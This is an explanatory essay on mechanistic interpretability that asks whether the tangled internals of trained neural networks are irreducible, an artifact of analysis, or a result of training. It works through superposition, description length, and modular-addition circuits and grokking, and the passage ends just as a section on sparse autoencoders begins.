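# Is the messiness of neural networks irreducible, or an artifact of how we analyse them?

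## What "messy", "irreducible" and "artifact" mean here

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that nobody sets by hand. A training procedure called gradient descent starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on example data. Its builders can read every number in the network and repeat every step of its arithmetic, but they still mostly cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to explain how trained networks work by identifying what their parts do.

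The parts of a neural network rarely look tidy. One unit responds to several seemingly unrelated things, one behaviour draws on many units, and when a researcher removes a unit, others often make up for the loss. Researchers disagree about where this mess comes from. Perhaps the computation really is so complicated that no description of it could be much shorter than the weights. Perhaps researchers are analysing it in the wrong units, as if they had written down a simple tune as a list of air-pressure readings. Or perhaps the mess is real, but training the network differently would have avoided it.

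### Inside a transformer

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common such function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights are fixed after training. Each position in the resulting list is a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation.

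Most of the language models discussed below are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes them in a form suited to analysing their parts. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, which is a layer of ordinary neurons. Each layer reads the current vector and adds its output to it. The running sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs is called the residual stream. A final matrix turns the stream into scores for the next token.

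An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel to move information from one token's position to another's. Each head uses one pair of matrices (query and key) to score how much each position should draw on the positions before it, and another pair (value and output) to determine what information to copy. The MLP neurons work on each position separately.

A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions have written to the stream. The stream's basis, the set of directions used to write its activations as numbers, is arbitrary. If we rotate the stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model behaves exactly as before. Inside an MLP layer the basis does matter, because the ReLU acts on each neuron separately and a rotation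 would change the result.

### Features and superposition

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a direction in activation space that they take to represent one property of the input. A common example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", as if gender had its own direction. Some features have their own neuron, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image classifier, fires for both cats and cars. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, review evidence that attention heads are also polysemantic and that some representations are spread over several layers.

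A popular explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions that are seldom active together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it in a model small enough to check by hand. The model compresses a list of features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then tries to recover the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a list of adjustable offsets. With five features and two dimensions, the model learns to keep only the two most important features, at right angles, if the features are nearly always present. It can keep all five, as directions spread around the plane, if each feature is absent most of the time.

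The arithmetic shows why that works. Suppose the five directions sit 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a pentagon, and one feature is active at strength 1. Its own readout gets 1, its two neighbours get 0.31 each, and the two on the far side get −0.81. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31s. The offset also weakens the true reading slightly, but longer vectors can make up for that. If two features that are not neighbours are active together, each cancels most of the other (1 − 0.81 = 0.19), while the absent feature between them reads 0.62 and wrongly appears in the output. This is interference, and superposition is useful only as long as it is rare. Elhage and colleagues suggest on this basis that real networks are noisily simulating larger, sparser ones.

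Researchers observe polysemantic units, but superposition is only one possible explanation for them. Two neurons could each respond to the same two features, even with enough neurons for one feature each, because the features' directions lie at an angle to both neurons. A unit that seems polysemantic may also have a single meaning that people have no word for, a possibility that OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* raises about neurons that are hard to explain briefly. Researchers who suspect superposition often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

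### Three views of the mess

On the irreducible view, no description of a trained network's computation is much shorter than its weights, whatever units the description uses. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) makes the classic case for this view. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it unbeatably. Nobody has found comparable rules for Go, despite a long tradition of instruction books, and any small set of rules leaves a great deal still to learn. Much of the world is like Go. For example, no principle would let someone work out that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns hold them. The code that trains an image classifier therefore fits in under 100 lines, while the trained network has millions of weights, because most of the information came from the data.

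This is mostly an argument about tasks. It makes it likely that a network which knows a lot will be long. It does not show that the machinery for looking up and combining the facts is long as well, or that a network with a simple task has to be a tangle. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that somebody may one day find an intermediate language in which trained networks have compact descriptions. A related worry comes from Chris Olah of Anthropic, who thinks much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", a remark quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay of October 2026. (Something could of course be hard to observe and still be short.)

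On the artifact view, the mess comes from describing the network in the wrong units and shrinks when we find better ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that networks only seem to carry out "monolithic, irreducible transformations". They split the weights into parameter components, which are vectors in weight space that sum to the network's full weights. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire also thinks the problem lies in the analysis, but defends the neuron as a unit and blames poor tools and lazy explanations. "Polysemanticity is often more a claim about the observer than the neuron," Cammarata writes in an essay quoted in *I Can See Everything*. People who agree that the mess is an artifact can therefore disagree about which units would remove it.

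On the training view, the mess is really in the weights, but it comes from the training method, so a different method would give a tidier network. Cammarata's list of reasons why a neuron may resist explanation also allows for this, under "bad learning". Sharkey and colleagues hope for networks that come "pre-carved", and list ways to get them: forcing most weights to zero, using activation functions that let only a few neurons fire, and rewarding modular layouts. They also report that many attempts to make activations interpretable in this way have reduced performance, and that superposition has tended to return.

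The views come apart when someone changes the decomposition or the training and holds everything else still.

| | Same weights, new units | Same task, new training |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible view | Total length hardly falls; a saving in one place returns as a cost in another | Equally capable networks stay about as long |
| Artifact view | Total length falls sharply at the same accuracy | Unnecessary; a retrained network may look just as tangled until someone analyses it in the right units |
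| Training view | Some gain, then a stubborn remainder | Equal performance with a much shorter description |

Irreducibility is a property of one network and by itself implies nothing about similar networks. The prediction about retraining comes from the usual explanation for irreducibility, which is that the task is complex. The answer may also differ between parts of a network, which might contain a compact algorithm, some leftovers from training and a long table of facts. Superposition is a mixed case. Five overlapping features look simple when described as five directions, which favours the artifact view, but the interference between them is in the weights, and changing the units of analysis won't remove it.

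### Description length at a fixed fidelity

A description is "shorter" here if it takes fewer bits to write down, including the bits needed to specify the units it is written in. This number of bits is its description length. Writing down a network's million weights at 16 bits each takes 16 million bits, or two megabytes, so a shorter description of that network must take fewer.

Descriptions have to be compared at a stated accuracy. "It predicts the next word" is a very short description of a language model, but nearly useless. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) uses the standard two-part measure of description length, L(M) + L(D | M), which adds the bits needed for a model M to the bits needed for whatever M fails to predict in the data D. Because the analyst has complete access to a neural network, *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis,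 Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter method, which is to fix a tolerance for error first and then look for the least complex description that stays within it. Without a common tolerance, an analyst can always get a shorter description by leaving more out.

Matching outputs is not enough either, because two programs can sort the same lists by different steps. Gauderis and colleagues therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs agree, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps agree too. In the cases below, a description counts as faithful only if it is faithful in both ways.

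The irreducible view, in any interesting form, denies that a network has a short description whose own parts one can follow from input to output. Being short is not enough, because Lillicrap and Kording's hundred lines of code, together with the training data and the random seed, will regenerate the weights exactly on a machine with reproducible arithmetic. If the training data follow a simple rule, all of this fits on a page. A zip file of the weights is also a shorter description. But a reader can use either one only by unpacking it into the full set of weights, which are as hard to follow as before.

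### A matrix that only looks dense

Take the two-by-two matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns the pair (x, y) into (2x + y, x + 2y), so both outputs depend on both inputs. Feed it (4, 2) and out comes (10, 8). Now follow the sum and the difference of the pair instead of its two members. The sum went from 6 to 18; the difference was 2 and stayed 2. This holds for any input:

(2x + y) + (x + 2y) = 3(x + y)

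(2x + y) − (x + 2y) = x − y

In a basis turned by 45 degrees, with axes along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the matrix independently scales the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1.

Ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part to see what changes, would confuse an analyst who stayed with the original axes. Setting the upper-right 1 to zero changes the outputs to 2x and x + 2y. Their sum is now 3x + 2y and their difference is x − 2y. Deleting one weight has disrupted both scalings, so each weight seems to be involved in everything.

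So far this example illustrates the artifact view, but the new basis also takes numbers to describe. A symmetric n-by-n matrix contains n(n + 1)/2 independent numbers, since the entries below the diagonal repeat the ones above. In its best basis it needs only n scalings, but specifying which way the axes point takes another n(n − 1)/2 numbers, which brings the total back to n(n + 1)/2. The small matrix takes three numbers before the change (2, 1, 2) and three after (3, 1, 45 degrees). For n = 1,000, the total is 500,500 both before and after, but 499,500 of those numbers now specify the basis. The diagonal matrix looks simple because the change of basis has moved the complexity into the axes, without removing any of it.

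Changing axes reduces the number of values needed only if there is some further regularity. The axes may follow a rule, as they do for matrices whose natural axes are waves of fixed frequencies, which one formula generates at any size. Or most of the scalings may be zero. If only ten of the thousand are nonzero, 9,955 numbers replace the 500,500. Several matrices may also share the same axes. A hundred such matrices need 50,050,000 numbers separately, but 599,500 if they all share one basis. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change what the model does, so an analyst can choose new axes there without adding numbers to the description, but the same choice must apply to the whole stream.

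The same accounting applies to larger decompositions. The entries in a dictionary of features count toward the total complexity. As Gauderis and colleagues point out, splitting a complicated part into simple ones makes each part simpler but the connections between them more complex. The split is worth making only if the total complexity falls.

### What a failed search can prove

If a short description of a network passes the fidelity test, the irreducible view is false for that network at that fidelity. No result could confirm the view as decisively.

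The reason is that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, cannot be computed in general. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) describes a search that runs every program no longer than the string itself (plus a constant) and keeps the shortest one that prints the string. The search fails because some programs never stop, and no general procedure can tell which. A program still running after a year might be in an endless loop or about to print the string. Any explicit description gives an upper bound on the complexity, as *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts it, but nobody can in general certify that the description is the shortest. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) recounts a stronger limit that Gregory Chaitin proved in the early 1970s. A sound formal system cannot prove that any specific string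 is more complex than the system itself, give or take a constant. Capping the programs' running time makes the search finite, but the number of candidates still doubles with every extra bit of program length.

The mathematical support for the irreducible view is a counting argument. There are far fewer short descriptions than long strings, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. If trained weights were arbitrary numbers, they would probably be incompressible, but they aren't arbitrary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the fact that networks generalise, meaning they succeed on inputs they never saw in training by exploiting regularities in the data, and they equate this kind of structure with compressibility. That is a good reason to expect some short structure in a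 network that generalises well, but it doesn't establish how much. A long record of failed searches for a short description is at best weak evidence that none exists, and its strength depends on how good the search methods were.

### The whole, the single input and the human reader

Arguments about messiness often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the whole network has a short description, whether each input has one, and whether people can understand it.

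Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, define a network's mechanisms as the components that minimise description length per data point. Bushnaq and colleagues later show with a contrived example that this definition can fail badly without further conditions. Suppose each input in the dataset has its own component, built to reproduce the network's output on that input by itself. With a million inputs, naming the component in use takes only 20 bits. But there are a million components, none of them has anything to do with how the network works, and they don't cover inputs outside the dataset. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the components not needed for an input can be removed in any combination without changing the output. They concede that even then, a short list of the weights in use is only a stand-in for a short account of what those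 weights compute.

There can also be a real difference between the complexity of the whole network and the complexity of what it does on one input. A network that has stored a million facts may need only three of them to answer a question about balloons. Lillicrap and Kording would then be right about the size of the whole, but an analyst could still give a short, faithful account of each answer.

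A short description isn't necessarily one that people can understand. Queloz and Beckmann observe that a stenographer could copy Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions in shorthand and learn nothing about the planets, whereas Kepler compressed it into three laws. Lillicrap and Kording note that engineers had reduced image classifiers to roughly 100,000 parameters without making them easier to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore count separately how much is needed to match a network's parts to human concepts. They acknowledge that their hope of keeping this amount small rests on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that most of the important behaviour of such a system is humanly understandable. A description can also be long but easy for anyone to use, like a telephone directory, which can hardly be compressed.

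## Modular addition: a clean algorithm and the training that tidied it

Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks, where five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock because the count starts again at twelve. More generally, (a + b) mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so (100 + 50) mod 113 is 37. If a network learned this one-line rule and still had no short description, that would be strong evidence for the irreducible view, because the complexity of the task could not explain the complexity of the network.

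Researchers took up this task because of grokking, a delayed jump from memorising to generalising during training. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on several small algorithmic tasks and held back some examples as a test. The networks got every training example right while still doing badly on the test, which normally means that a network has memorised its data and won't improve. But test accuracy often rose sharply much later in training.

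In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a network that had grokked. It was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and about 227,000 weights. Given two numbers below 113 and an equals sign, it had to output the numbers' sum mod 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

### Adding by rotation

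The network turns addition into rotation. Pick a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. Each number a then has a place on a circle, at the angle wa, and adding b means turning by a further wb. The wrap-around takes care of itself, since p steps make exactly k full turns. Nanda and colleagues found these steps in the weights, running at several frequencies at once:

1. The embedding turns the two inputs into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
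2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the coordinates of the summed angle, using two school identities: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The last matrices give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. The scores from the different frequencies add up, and the highest total wins.

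A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, including zero, and here that happens only at the correct c. For example, when p = 7, the correct c for 3 + 6 is 2, because 9 is 2 mod 7.

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
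| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer already scores highest, but its lead is only 0.38. Adding a second frequency raises the lead to 1.60, because both waves peak at c = 2 and mostly differ elsewhere.

At p = 113, a single frequency would barely separate the right answer, which scores 1, from the highest-scoring wrong answer, which always scores 0.998. The network uses five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At k = 14, the number eight places from the right answer scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to almost exactly one turn. The other four frequencies give that number scores of −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five count equally, its total is 1.4 and the right answer's is 5.

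### How much shorter this is

The evidence for this reading comes from the weights and from ablations. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The matrix that carries neuron activations to output scores has 113 × 512 = 57,856 entries. In the wave basis only ten directions matter, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, and the rest is under 0.55% of the matrix by magnitude. That cuts 57,856 numbers to 5,120. Most neurons work at a single frequency and need only two of the ten directions, which reduces the count further. Describing the new basis doesn't cancel the saving, as it did for the dense symmetric matrix in the previous section, because one formula generates all the waves.

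The ablations show that the network depends on these directions. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything the neurons contribute along them, the network did worse than uniform guessing. When they kept only the waves at the key frequencies in the output scores, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) fell by 70%, so the part that the short description leaves out was slightly harmful. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines of one frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%.

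This result supports the artifact view about as strongly as any result could. The weights look like a jumble when written as connections between neurons and numbers, but like five rotations when written as waves. Addition is an easy case, though. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that some other modular operations have no analytical algorithm to look for, which makes exact analysis much harder.

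Nanda and colleagues also did not explain how a layer of ReLUs, which has no obvious way to multiply, produces the products in step 2. The formulas only describe what the neurons compute.

### The clock and the pizza

Attention can multiply, because it scales the information it moves by a score that also depends on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied what networks learn when attention can't do this. They trained networks on sums mod 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed so that both inputs always counted equally. They named the algorithm described above the "clock", and concluded that the networks with fixed attention used a different one, the "pizza".

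The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle, which takes no multiplication. An ordinary clock face shows why that helps. The pairs 5 + 8 and 10 + 3 both make 1 o'clock. The midpoint between 5 and 8 lies in the direction of half past six, and the midpoint between 10 and 3 lies in the direction of half past twelve, exactly opposite. Both are on one line through the centre, and so is the midpoint of every other pair that makes 1 o'clock. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network has to work out which line the midpoint is on. In symbols, the midpoint is

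cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The MLP then doubles the angle, from w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b), which also merges the two ends of each line. The score for c is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are.

The extra factor is a weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs have the centre as their midpoint. The network can't distinguish them, although their sums differ. With a prime p, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. Zhong and colleagues saw this when they cut a fixed-attention network down to a single circle. Accuracy fell to 32.8%, with the failures at particular distances between a and b. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%, since pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually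 not opposite on another.

The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores for the isolated circles, while the clock formula explained 75%. In the whole networks, the scores for correct answers depended strongly on the distance between the inputs when attention was fixed, and much less when it was learned. Zhong and colleagues concluded that small changes in architecture and settings can produce qualitatively different algorithms for the same sums, sometimes several in one network. This was discouraging for anyone hoping that a simple task leads to a simple network.

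### An integral made of neurons

Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input through the MLP and showed that it doubles the angle. The resulting table is no shorter than the layer it describes. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the layer does the doubling in the fixed-attention networks.

Each neuron has one main frequency and a phase φ, an angle that sets where on the circle it responds most. Leaving aside the factor for the distance between a and b, which all neurons of that frequency share, the neuron's activation is ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)). The neuron then adds to the score of each candidate c with weight cos(wc + 2φ). So the phase on the way out is twice the phase on the way in, and this holds for almost every neuron. The phases are also spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up many such neurons therefore approximates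 an integral over all phases:

∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The right-hand side is the score the network needs. Substituting u = w(a + b)/2 + φ shows why the equation holds. The outgoing weight becomes cos(2u − w(a + b − c)), which expands to cos(2u)cos(w(a + b − c)) + sin(2u)sin(w(a + b − c)). The sine term's contributions at u and −u cancel. The ReLU keeps only the values of u between −π/2 and π/2, and over that range cos(u)cos(2u) integrates to ⅔.

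Each neuron acts as one rectangle in a rough estimate of the area under a curve. Suppose there were only five neurons, with phases of 0, ±72 and ±144 degrees, and that a + b and c were both 0. The neuron at 0 contributes 1, the two at ±72 degrees contribute 0.31 × (−0.81) = −0.25 each, and the ReLU sets the two at ±144 degrees to zero. The total is 0.5, and multiplying it by the width of a rectangle (2π/5, or 1.26) gives 0.63, close to the exact answer of 0.67. The trained network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely has 512 neurons for four frequencies, an average of 128 rectangles per frequency. A researcher who removed one neuron would see almost no effect and might well call the layer redundant, but the neurons are no more redundant than the rectangles in any numerical integral.

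This reduces the description of a neuron from 118 numbers (its response to each of 59 inputs and its effect on each of 59 outputs) to four (a frequency, a phase and two strengths). Yip and colleagues checked all inputs by brute force and found that the sum over neurons was within 3 to 5% of the exact integral.

Yip and colleagues also held the explanation to a harder standard, called compact proofs, which Jason Gross and colleagues introduced in 2024. By this standard, someone who understands a network should be able to prove something about its behaviour with less computation than it takes to try every input. Trying all 3,481 pairs on this MLP takes on the order of 228 million multiplications, while a proof that reads each weight once and does a little work per input takes on the order of 69,000 steps. Yip and colleagues found such a proof, but it guarantees only that the error is below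 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency. They attribute the gap between this bound and the actual error to the irregular spacing of the rectangles. Where the rectangles crowd together in one place and thin out in the next, the errors partly cancel, and nobody knows how to account for that with so little computation. The short description is accurate in practice, but much of its accuracy can't yet be derived and still has to be measured.

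It also fits some networks better than others. Out of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and 27 more had fewer than ten exceptions. Of the 100 with no exceptions, the phase doubled cleanly at every frequency in 78, and the phases were roughly evenly spaced in 54.

Some of what the first account left out matters. The clock formula explains 98% of the variation in the whole network's output scores, while the pizza formula explains 86%, which is strange for a network that averages its inputs. Yip and colleagues traced this to a faint second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. Its contribution is proportional to −cos(w(a − b))cos(w(a + b − c)). When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the second wave supports the right answer exactly where the pizza algorithm is weakest. An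 analyst who assumed that each neuron has only one frequency would have dismissed this wave as noise.

### One algorithm or several?

That second wave also weakens the case for two algorithms, since it shows that a network can average its inputs and still produce scores like a clock's. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' trained clock and pizza networks and looked at all neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in what reaches those neurons, and the inputs formed a filled disc. Averaging two points on a circle produces such a disc, whereas a true clock would have put every input on the rim.

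The same pattern held across hundreds of newly trained networks. With fixed or learned attention, neurons responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which was supposed to be the mark of a pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that the clock's geometry can't occur at this layer if a neuron treats its two inputs alike, as these neurons nearly always do. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, without adding them first, look different because their inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. But the torus is still simply related to the disc, since adding the coordinates for a to those for b flattens one into the other.

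*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes one template for all of these networks. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a whole number below 91 from its remainders after division by 7 and 13 (remainders 3 and 10 leave only the number 10). Each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the groups overlap at the correct one. The narrowing is approximate because a prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by. The researchers show that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and they found about that many in trained networks with learned embeddings. In MLP-only networks up to four layers deep, they could replace every neuron with fitted waves and keep 100% test accuracy.

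Most of the difference between clock and pizza thus seems to have come from how researchers described the networks. They had compared single neurons and output patterns, and the difference shrank once they compared whole groups of neurons. Some of it remains, because the output scores of the two kinds of network still depend to different degrees on the distance between a and b. The template also fits the different networks partly because it is vague. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard search algorithm that one programmer writes with a queue and another with a linked list. The networks match at that level, but a description that reproduced the steps of a particular network would have to include the details the template omits.

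Other differences between networks are clearly in the weights. A network with one hidden layer and no learned embedding uses all of the roughly p/2 available frequencies. Adding an embedding or a second layer cuts this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered how to cause this drop but say they don't know why it happens.

### Three phases of training

While it is learning, a network contains more than the rotation algorithm. Nanda and colleagues tracked their network through training with two measures based on the finished algorithm. For restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies in the output, which shows how well the general algorithm would do alone. For excluded loss, they removed only those frequencies and measured the loss on the training examples, which shows how much of the network's success on those examples comes from memorising.

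| Phase | Passes through the training data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Rises | Begins to fall | High |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The network had already built the addition algorithm by the cleanup phase, when its test score rose. *A Toy Model of Universality*, a 2023 follow-up, describes the memorised solution as "noise" that drowned out the general one until the general one became dominant. During cleanup, the sum of the squared weights fell sharply and the weights became much sparser in the wave basis.

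This is good evidence for the training view. The network got every training example right after both 9,000 and 14,000 passes, but at 9,000 it also held a large memorised remainder, which further training removed. No choice of units would have made that remainder go away, because it was in the weights and affected the output.

Order can also arise without cleanup. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler two-layer network with p = 23. They trained it mainly on all possible pairs, which left no test set and no delayed generalisation, yet each neuron still ended up with a single frequency. Every neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. For a simplified version of the network with small starting weights, He and colleagues prove that the frequency which starts out strongest, with its incoming and outgoing phases best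 aligned, outgrows the others. Waves can represent addition, but that doesn't guarantee that training will find them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) traces their selection to statistics of the training data.

When He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs, the network did grok. It first memorised pairs whose mirror image (b, a) was also in the training set, and test accuracy fell from 5% to zero. The dominant frequency in each neuron then kept growing while the training penalty on large weights removed the others. Unlike in the transformer, the weights kept growing overall during the first part of this generalisation, so the phases differ somewhat between the two networks.

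### Why the general circuit wins

The penalty on large weights, called weight decay, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss, so training trades accuracy against weight size. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain how this leads to cleanup in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still reduce its loss by making its scores larger, and so its answers more confident, but larger scores need larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. When two circuits give the same answers, training shifts weight towards the more efficient one.

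Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A circuit that memorises has to store each new example, so it needs larger weights to stay equally confident, whereas a circuit that adds doesn't have to change. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so many real sums that the general circuit produced nearly all of the output. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce scores of the same size, while the general ones did not.

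Grokking also requires that the general circuit take longer to learn. In a simulation where both circuits grew equally fast, test loss fell together with training loss, with no delay. Nanda and colleagues saw the same in real networks trained on plenty of data.

The account implies a critical dataset size, at which the two circuits are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues used it to predict previously unreported failures of cleanup. They took a network that had already grokked and continued training it on a small subset of the data. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to nearly zero. This collapse, which they call ungrokking, happened even though the network saw no new examples. Near the critical size, they expected neither circuit to dominate. Of 200 networks trained on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, at least six ended with a clear late rise to middling test accuracy,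 in one case 83%. Many others hovered at a middling level for millions of passes before they generalised fully.

Stronger weight decay did not prevent ungrokking, and the final accuracy was the same across a range of strengths. Weight decay favours small weights, which need not give a short description or a general rule. Here it favours the general rule only when there is enough data. With a few dozen examples, the lookup table it favours may well also be the shorter description.

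It is less clear what happens without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, meaning a pressure towards simpler solutions. Other researchers have seen grokking without any regularisation, though it was usually slower. Varma and colleagues accept that this makes their explanation incomplete, and suspect that gradient descent itself exerts a weaker pressure towards simpler solutions.

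Some unregularised networks may get stuck and stay messy partly because of rounding, as Lucas Prieto and colleagues argued in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.00000005 to 1 gives exactly 1. When a network is so confident that it gives the wrong answers a combined probability below that, its loss on the example can round to zero, leaving little signal to change the network further.

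### Does cleanup happen in language models?

Language models usually see each text about once, whereas the transformer above went through its 3,800 sums thousands of times. Varma and colleagues also point out that grokking on sums is sharp because there are only two kinds of circuit, one learned quickly but inefficient and the other learned slowly but efficient. A language model needs circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and these vary widely in efficiency and in how fast they are learned, so any cleanup would probably be gradual and scattered.

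*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters and public training checkpoints. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Using ten checkpoints, Li and colleagues counted a text as memorised once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. They found what they call local grokking, in which scores on related benchmark questions began to rise only after memorisation, with a delay that differed between groups of data.

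They also found that, after memorisation, texts from the same domain came to use more similar sequences of experts, and the choice of experts changed more smoothly from layer to layer. Both trends correlated with benchmark accuracy, at above 0.92 in absolute value. But there were at most ten checkpoints to correlate, and any two quantities that drift steadily through training will correlate strongly. The measures also cover only which experts the router picks, so we can't tell from them whether the experts themselves became simpler or more complicated. And in the final layer, the routes grew less alike. So the result is evidence of more sharing between inputs, which may go with a shorter description of the network but doesn't establish one.

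Li and colleagues lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint before running the benchmarks, so that the model could follow instructions. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) argues that this makes it unclear how much of the delay comes from pretraining. It instead uses pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and tracks both delayed generalisation and changes in the model's internal representations across checkpoints.

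There is better evidence for circuit formation than for cleanup. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports two examples of structure that appeared before the matching ability. In one language model, attention patterns that follow syntax emerged before scores on a grammar test improved. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance had plateaued. Neither example involves removing memorised leftovers. According to the survey, nobody has yet shown that the quantitative findings about grokking carry over to large-scale pretraining.

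A late jump in test scores can also occur without a change of mechanism. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) compared transformers that had grokked a reasoning task with others that had not, and found that both followed the same internal reasoning paths. Grokking connected memorised facts to circuits that already existed. In some cases, which the paper calls "fake grokking", test scores showed the typical late jump although no general circuit had formed.

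## Sparse autoencoders: what a feature dictionary misses and invents

The modular addition networks looked simple once researchers wrote their weights as waves, a natural guess for a task in which numbers wrap around. Nobody has a comparable guess for a language model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from the activations of one layer, so the analyst doesn't have to guess them. From 2023 on, researchers used SAEs in the first large attempt to show that language models look messy mainly because they are read neuron by neuron.

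### Training a dictionary

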